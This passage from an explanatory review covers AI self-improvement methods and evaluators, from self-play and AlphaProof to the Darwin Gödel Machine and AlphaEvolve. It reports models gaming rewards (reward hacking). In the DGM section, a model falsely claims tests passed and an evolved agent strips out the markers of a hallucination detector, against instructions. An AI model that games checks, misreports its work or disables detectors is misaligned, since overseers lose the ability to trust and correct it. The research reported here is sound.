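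*Dr. Zero* (2026) brings in information from outside the model. Its proposer writes questions that a solver must answer by searching, often in several steps. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions that take more steps. People write neither the questions nor the answers, but the system depends on a search engine and what it finds.

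Some successors train on tasks with no definite answer. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a third model, a judge, alongside the Challenger and the Solver, so the system can also train on tasks that no program can mark. The judge learns from predefined pairs of better and worse responses, so part of the standard for judging responses still comes from outside the loop.

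According to Chen and colleagues, self-play for language models works remarkably well where a program can check the result, as in formal theorem proving. They also cite a study which found that self-play will probably deteriorate unless something controls which examples enter training and something ties the reward to reality. R-Zero filters its training examples but bases its reward only on the Solver's own votes, which is consistent with its decline after three rounds.

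### SPIRAL and SEAL: language games and self-written lessons

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) returned to actual games, where the rules determine who wins. One language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

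Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so a win from that side says less about how well the model played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each game and role, and trains on the difference between the result R and that average:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, then A = R − b

The constant α sets how slowly the average changes. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning before each move. Its responses shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

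After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. None of the training games contained benchmark problems. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7.

The choice of opponent mattered too. When a model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it found ways to exploit that opponent. Under self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so it always had a well-matched opponent, as AlphaGo Zero did.

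The gains were much smaller for models with more prior training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned from R1's reasoning gained 1.4. This pattern suggests that some of the 10-point gain in base models came from getting them to use abilities they already had. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of this whole family of methods.

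*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model is given new material, such as a passage of text, and writes a *self-edit*. The self-edit contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. An inner loop fine-tunes the model using the self-edit, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop trains the original model to be more likely to write self-edits like those that led to better answers.

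For text passages, the self-edits were lists of facts that followed from the passage. After fine-tuning on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Using its own lists raised this to 39.7% before the outer loop had trained it to write them, and to 47.0% afterwards. The trained model's lists also worked better than lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

The second test used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, and each self-edit chose training settings and ways to vary the examples. After the outer loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before it. The test was small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

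SEAL comes closer than the other methods to improving the improver, because it rewards the model for changing itself well. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold around the model. But in SEAL and in that study's own experiments, the model can only write training data and settings, and a fixed procedure updates the model. People also supply the passages and the questions that determine the reward.

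### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Of these systems, AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, is the most similar to AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose proof checker verifies them.

The statement to be proved corresponds to the starting position in a game, and each proof step to a move. Lean either rejects a step or shows what is left to prove. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search and then learns from the results, which here are proofs that Lean has confirmed.

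Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a program that kept proving one theorem would learn little about the rest of mathematics, so AlphaProof needed a vast supply of statements. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a version of Google's Gemini translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. The statements outnumber the problems because one problem can be translated in many ways. Even a wrong translation can be useful for training, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the statement as written.

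AlphaProof also trains while working on the hardest problems. It generates millions of variations on a problem, practises proving them, and returns to the original with a network adapted to it. AlphaProof creates its own tasks in this phase, although each one derives from a problem that a person set.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a result equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the hardest took days of computing, while human contestants have nine hours in total. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the researchers reported limitations on other kinds of difficult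 problem.

Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but it can't verify that the formal statement matches the question a person meant to ask, or that the theorem is worth proving. Go doesn't have this problem because the whole goal is to win under the rules.

### What carries over from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's search could find moves that its network had rated poorly. Of the systems here, only AlphaProof has a comparable search. The others mostly sample several answers and reinforce the good ones, so the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn to succeed more often. This is why so much effort goes into finding tasks of the right difficulty.

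The language models also start with far more knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, whose network began with random weights. "Zero data" in the titles of these papers means only that people supply no tasks or answers for the final stage of training. By then, the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code.

Because of that head start, practice at one task can also improve these models at another. A language model uses the same weights for programming puzzles, poker and algebra, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. For most of these systems, though, the evidence for this comes from small models and a few benchmarks, and the gains are far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's rise from random play to superhuman Go.

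| System | Source of tasks | Source of the verdict | Simulator | Opponent | What carries over to untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Positions from its own games | Rules of Go | Rules of Go | Its own best version | Nothing outside Go; each new game needed a new network |
| STaR and RLVR | People | Answer key or tests | None, except where code runs | None | Varies; coding-trained models gained 0.65 points in mathematics on average |
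| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | Python | None; the proposer sets the difficulty | Mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1 after code puzzles (7B code model) |
| R-Zero | The Challenger | Majority vote of the Solver | None | None; the Challenger sets the difficulty | General reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2 (4B model) |
| SPIRAL | Three games chosen by people | Rules of the games | Game software | The current model | Eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 (4B model) |
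| SEAL | Passages and puzzles from people | Questions and answers from people | None; each self-edit needs real fine-tuning | None | Better self-edits for new passages and eight new puzzles |
| AlphaProof | Human problems translated into Lean, plus its own variations | Lean | Lean | None | Three of five non-geometry Olympiad problems, with extra training on variations of the hardest |

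## Who or what judges that a change is an improvement

A self-improvement loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator doesn't score better versions above worse ones, the loop can't select improvements, even with more computing power. AlphaGo Zero kept getting stronger for 40 days with the rules of Go as its evaluator, while R-Zero used its own majority vote and its scores fell after three rounds.

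### From proof checkers to a model's opinion of itself

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, because they accept only valid proofs. Running the code comes next. Tests and benchmarks are reliable but incomplete, so a sorting program may pass twenty tests and still crash on an empty list. Below these are learned judges, which include *reward models* (networks trained to predict how good an answer is) and language models prompted to grade answers. A learned judge is limited by its own competence, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model's assessment of its own answers comes last, whether it is based on the model's confidence or on the agreement among those answers.

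AlphaProof therefore had the best kind of evaluator, Absolute Zero the second best, and R-Zero the worst. Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement follow the same order, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Their caution is sensible because the tasks differ as well as the evaluators. The more reliable evaluators also cover fewer tasks. A proof checker handles only formal proofs, while a model can be used to evaluate anything. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, need not extend to the other skills that AI research requires.

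The survey also describes an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without an outside check, the amount of change from one round to the next fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made the answers change more again. This suggests that the answers had stalled before they were finished, although the experiment measured change and not quality.

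Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between improving a system against a fixed, external evaluator, which they call *bounded self-refinement*, and letting the system change the evaluator too, which they call *open-ended recursive self-improvement*. Scores on a fixed test can at least be compared over time, but if the system can rewrite the test, a higher score may mean only that the test got easier. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind.

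### How much a checker adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found a way to measure what an evaluator contributes. They have a model f answer questions, have a checker g score the answers, and compare the accuracy of the accepted answers with the accuracy of all of them. The difference is the *generation–verification gap*:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the model's average accuracy, û is the score g gives an answer, and w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, so f[w(û)] is the model with its rejected answers removed. When the model checks its own work, f and g are the same model.

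Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 30 times. The checker accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 27, and 20% of the wrong ones, which is 14. Of the 41 accepted answers, 66% are right, so the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all the answers is 36 percentage points. If training makes the model produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted set, its accuracy will rise from 30% to 66% without anyone giving it the correct answer.

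A checker raises the share of right answers only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 30 of 100 answers are right, a checker that accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers would let through 27 right and 63 wrong, which is still 30% right. A stricter checker that accepted 5% of each would also leave the share unchanged.

People often argue that models can improve themselves because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Song and colleagues tested this by having models from several families write 128 answers to each problem and grade them. On school mathematics, the smallest models mostly gained nothing from filtering their answers by their own grades. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering gained every model less than one percentage point, including one that answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because a model that never learned a fact can't recognise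 it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is easy, only the largest models benefited. One with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points.

They also paired models with different checkers. The gap widened when the checker was stronger and narrowed when the answering model was stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. So as a loop improves the model, the checker has more trouble spotting its mistakes.

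### Why later rounds gain less

If the checker in the example let through a random fifth of the wrong answers every time, a second round would raise accuracy from 66% to about 90%, and a third to over 97%. But a checker's mistakes usually follow a pattern. Suppose it accepted those 14 wrong answers because they all leave out the conversion from minutes to hours, and the checker doesn't detect that error. After the first round, these are the only errors the model still makes. The checker accepts them all along with the right answers, so the gap is zero and the model stays at 66% however many rounds follow.

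Song and colleagues saw something close to this when they repeated the process with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it fell no more slowly in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Some of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came from learning to put the answer in the expected format.

The models' answers also became less varied. In later rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. In the example, these would be the three right answers that the checker threw out.

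### Models that grade their own answers

A checker that improved along with the model might avoid this. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried to build one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one out of five. Training then made answers like its highest-graded one more likely and answers like its lowest-graded one less likely.

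Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model also got better at comparing two answers, agreeing with human rankings 78.7% of the time before the first round, 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. This 3-point gain was small next to the initial rise from 65.1% to 78.7%, which came from the grading examples based on human rankings.

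The answers also more than doubled in average length, and judges of this kind tend to give longer answers higher marks. A small test with human judges did favour the later versions, but the researchers themselves were the judges. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), researchers trained a version of Llama 3 for three rounds on a language model's grades. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%. The researchers reused the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed to the drop.

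*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation. As a model improves, its best and worst answers become more alike, so comparing them teaches it less. The paper proposes taking the good answers from a later, stronger version of the model and the bad ones from an earlier version. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the original method also neglects the judge, which stops improving while the model learns to exploit it. A successor called Meta-Rewarding therefore has the model grade its own grading, but the same problem then applies to this second round of grading, because the model is still the final judge.

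The stall doesn't always occur. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model graded individual steps of mathematical reasoning, and both its mathematics and its judging held up through the fourth version. A single step may be easier to judge than a whole answer, but four versions is a short run.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) recorded it in detail in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer. At first it did at least as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because the easiest way for it to match its own majority answer was to give the same answer every time, right or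 wrong.

Their mathematics shows why. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training on that vote ran to completion, the probability would become

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct.

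He and colleagues then trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, and in the other three its answer changed between right and wrong. Rewards based on different measures of confidence failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words, which led to very short answers because each extra word lowered the product. Others averaged the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, which taught it to pad with repetition. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

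The amount of data matters too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that such training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. Training a model on one problem also affects its answers to others, sometimes for the better. When He and colleagues trained the model on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it began to get two unrelated problems right. They had more lasting success with rewards from outside the model, though they call that evidence preliminary.

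Learned judges have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that when a model is optimised hard enough against a reward model, the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls. They also describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that detected this problem while running a model's training without human involvement. Some candidate models were setting records on its development test without doing any better on an external measure, so it began to count very high test scores against them. R-Zero had no external measure to compare with.

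### Model collapse and the supply of real data

A loop can also go wrong without anything exploiting the score. Model collapse, for example, may have contributed to R-Zero's decline. Chen and colleagues trace the concern about model collapse to a *Nature* paper by Shumailov and co-authors, who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of what they originally learned.

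Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions some obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A new model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and neither could any of its successors. If each round's training data also included some of the original documents, later models could learn the fact again.

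Later work supports keeping real data in the training data. Chen and colleagues describe a theory that treats real data, rewards for variety and looking up outside information as different ways of replacing what the loop loses. Another result shows that models degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, but how much is enough remains unknown. Zhang and colleagues cite a less hopeful finding that even a tiny fraction of generated text can trigger collapse and make additional training data useless.

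Song and colleagues note that a reliable verifier can also help by keeping bad examples out of the training data. AlphaGo Zero trained only on generated data, so the danger does not come from generated data as such.

### Does a correct score teach anything new?

When an answer key or a set of tests determines the score, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score is much harder to game. Researchers still disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

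The dispute centres on *pass@k*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@256 of over 99%, meaning a greater than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate to 60%, which is a large practical improvement, but the model could already solve the problem sometimes.

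*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one run, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The researchers also checked whether the original models were just guessing, and found that 24 of 25 hard problems one of them had solved had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They concluded that current RLVR draws on reasoning the original model could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

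Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can gain new abilities even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. RLVR typically tries each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) is almost 1, so further training on that problem can't raise it much but can make the answers less varied. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

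They then designed a method that concentrates on problems with no successes so far. Its pass@256 matched or beat the original model's on all four benchmarks. On three of them, the gain was less than half a percentage point. On the fourth, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. This shows that the decline isn't inevitable, but it is weak evidence for new abilities, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still solve it once in a thousand attempts.

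*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with outside help. In each of three rounds, the researchers showed a model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the new ideas came from the teacher, the result is more consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings than the title suggests.

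Two later papers found little net change in how many problems a model could solve after training. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard training lost 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta followed a small model through 13 stages of training, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that the model only got better at using what it knew, partly because its internal ability to detect reasoning mistakes barely changed.

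Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities may depend on what the model already knows. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills in new ways if they had already learned the separate skills. Otherwise it only made existing solutions more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), trained models could also combine skills, but they still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Some of the disagreement arises because "new ability" could reasonably include combining known skills or only finding a different kind of solution. Most of these experiments used small models, so they can't show what happens in the largest training runs.

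Even a perfect verifier can only confirm a good answer after the model has produced one. The evaluator limits which answers a self-improvement loop can reliably keep, but finding them depends on something else.

### Schaul's three conditions

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) builds both requirements into a theory of how far a system could improve with no new information from outside. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a learning agent in a closed system and an outside observer who decides what counts as good performance but can't send anything in. He argues that the agent can master any ability if its feedback, coverage and scale are all sufficient. He calls the process recursive when the agent's outputs become its inputs, whether or not each gain makes the next one easier.

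*Feedback* has to be informative and keep matching the observer's judgement. Since the observer can't intervene, the agent learns from a stand-in such as a reward function. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't correct the feedback. In R-Zero, for example, it couldn't correct an answer key that became increasingly inaccurate.

*Coverage* means the agent's experience has to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback can't ensure this, because an agent may never try the behaviour that would have earned the reward. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones looks like a failure of coverage.

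*Scale* means enough computing power and memory. Schaul sets this condition aside, arguing that computing power keeps growing and so the other two conditions are the lasting limits. That is reasonable for an argument about what is possible in principle, but a lab planning next year's training can't ignore the cost.

Schaul's example is a system whose observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote. The agent earns a point each time a checker accepts a new proof of a statement from a list of theorems and conjectures. It can also propose smaller results, prove them and build on them, and might eventually reach the proof the observer wants. He admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. For language in general, he thought no existing training method had good enough feedback. Predicting the next word can't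 take a model beyond its training data, human ratings come from outside the closed system, and a reward model trained on those ratings can be exploited.

Schaul proposes replacing one universal judge with many narrow *language games*, such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and scoring. Scoring one game reliably is easier than scoring everything a person might say. Something would still have to judge which games are worth playing, and Schaul expects anyone who built such a system to keep checking it from outside.

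## Agents that rewrite their own code and training software

In the systems described so far, people wrote the code that did the improving, and that code stayed the same throughout. A program that can write software could in principle edit its own code, including the part that makes the edits. In the best-known early design, the program would accept an edit only after proving mathematically that the edit would help.

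### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One works on the machine's task, and the other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own code. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine tries to maximise its utility u, the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

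u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code)

and the machine makes the rewrite as soon as it has one. The right-hand side covers everything the current code might go on to do, including finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, even the proof searcher. It can replace the utility function too, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

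Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because the search could take too long. The initial searcher runs every possible proof-generating program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 30 instructions long, that program gets 1/10³⁰ of the time, so the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long as running it alone. The machine can rewrite its searcher to be faster, but first it has to find a proof that the rewrite would help.

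The other obstacle is that useful edits rarely come with proofs. Proving that a new tool for running tests will help a coding agent, for example, would require axioms about how the agent's language model will respond to the tool, and no one has those. Engineers improve software all the time without proofs, by trying a change and measuring the result. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

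### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with this kind of trial. The system (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents that produce edited copies of themselves. The archive starts with one agent, a simple Python program built around a language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and replacing their entire contents.

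Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of coding tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The formula therefore favours good agents without spending the whole run on one of them.

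OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is its child.

The child attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the harder of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. The system discards any child that doesn't run or can no longer edit code. It adds all the others to the archive, even those that score worse than their parents, because a poor version may lead to a good one. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

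Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best score on Polyglot, which has coding exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These gains came from fairly ordinary edits, which let the agents view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage without rewriting the rest. The agents also retried when an attempt had changed nothing or only the tests, and used a model to choose the best of several solutions. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

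### How much the self-improvement added

A search through many edits might find good ones even if the agent making them never improved. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by having the original agent make every edit. In other comparison runs, they either removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest version, or always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50-task test |
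|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full run. Letting the agents improve as editors accounted for the other 11 points, and the archive mattered even more. The full run also gives more direct evidence that the agents became better editors, since 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

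A run of the full version on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The better agents tended to use more computing power per task, which accounts for some of the improvement. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%, but the SWE-bench figure comes from one run.

### An agent that disabled its detector

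The researchers inspected the logs and edits from the main runs and found no sign that agents had cheated on the benchmarks. Cheating was a real possibility because o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements.

The researchers did find cheating in a side experiment. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model in the SWE-bench agents, was given a very long text, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. They set the DGM to fix this. Their detector relied on markers that the scaffold attached to real tool calls. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up the call.

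One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing how often Claude invented tool calls. Another got a perfect score after only two edits in its line of descent, by removing the markers the detector relied on, which the instructions had told it to leave alone. Claude could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer recognise them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible.

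### A better scaffold around the same model

The DGM changed only the scaffold, not the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or of o3-mini, the OpenAI model that solved the Polyglot tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the scripts that train its model, but they did not try this because training a model takes so much computing power.

A person can read scaffold edits, undo them, or move them to another model without a training run. But the edits can't give a model knowledge or skills it lacks, except by connecting it to something that has them.

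The researchers tested the best evolved scaffolds with other models, and the size of the gain depended on the model. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the original scaffold, no better than its predecessor, and 59.5% in the evolved one. o3-mini improved from 23.0% to 33.0%.

On Polyglot, the model made much more difference. The original agent scored 14.2% with o3-mini and 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so changing the model beat the 30.7% that o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of scaffold edits. The evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One likely reason is that most Polyglot tasks involve writing a single file, so a model needs less help navigating a large project.

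The scaffolds also carried over partly to other tasks. The one evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as the one evolved on Polyglot itself. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) also evolves code by trial and selection, but it works on programs other than its own scaffold. One of those programs helps train Gemini, the family of Google models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so AlphaEvolve could affect the models it later uses.

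A person starts the process by providing instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator that scores new versions, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper on speeding up computation with encrypted data. AlphaEvolve then draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into prompts for the models. Google DeepMind (2025) says it uses the fast Gemini Flash for a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for more considered ones.

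The software compiles and runs each new program, the evaluator scores it, and the best correct programs go into the database for later rounds. To keep the search from settling too early on one approach, AlphaEvolve can evolve separate populations of programs, or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method found this way recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is a lot of machines at Google's scale, but the method improves how Google assigns work to its computers and does not make Gemini more capable.

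The more direct loop involves a kernel, a heavily used low-level routine, in Gemini's training software. DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. Halving the training time would take about 69 savings of 1% each, all from things AlphaEvolve had not already sped up. Faster training would make the next Gemini better at writing kernels only if Google used the saved time to train a stronger model.

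Google has since applied AlphaEvolve more widely. In a May 2026 update (Google DeepMind, 2026), Jeff Dean, then Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Google trains and runs its models on these chips, so better ones would help Gemini too. According to the update, the payments company Klarna also used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain for Gemini was only 1%, presumably because Google's engineers had already optimised their own training software heavily.

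People still decide what AlphaEvolve should improve, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts who spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar experience from a team that used it to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between the team's baseline and the best possible probe, but only after the team had designed the task, done a small run, worked out why its results were worse on new data than on the data AlphaEvolve had optimised for, and run it again.

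### Hyperagents and the editing of the improver

The DGM could rewrite its agents' tools, but not the procedure that chose what to improve. That procedure used a fixed request to o1, which the researchers had written specifically for coding. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that merely keep their improvements from those that change how they generate, evaluate or accept later ones, and uses the term "recursive development" only for the second kind.

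In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of this procedure editable. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The model's weights still don't change. The researchers put hyperagents into the DGM's archive, ran each experiment five times and reported the median.

The new version did about as well as the original on coding, where its Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It had a clearer advantage on other tasks. After 100 rounds, its best agents correctly predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper 71% of the time, while the original DGM's median score was zero. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, but the gap was not statistically significant.

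The hyperagents also started at zero on this task, which makes their improvement look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, while random guessing would have got half of them right.

The meta agents did develop some useful habits, writing code to track which versions had done well and keeping notes for later rounds. According to one note, a version had become too harsh a reviewer. According to a later note, an attempt to correct this had gone too far, and the agent was accepting 94% of papers.

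To test whether these habits were useful elsewhere, the researchers took hyperagents developed on paper review and reward design for simulated robots and had them grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents so that only the task agents could change. After 50 rounds, the best new task agents scored 0.63, while those made by the original meta agent still scored zero. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.10. The skill that carried over was mostly skill at improving agents. Some of it may have been as simple as fixing the output format, since every agent in the comparison started at or near zero.

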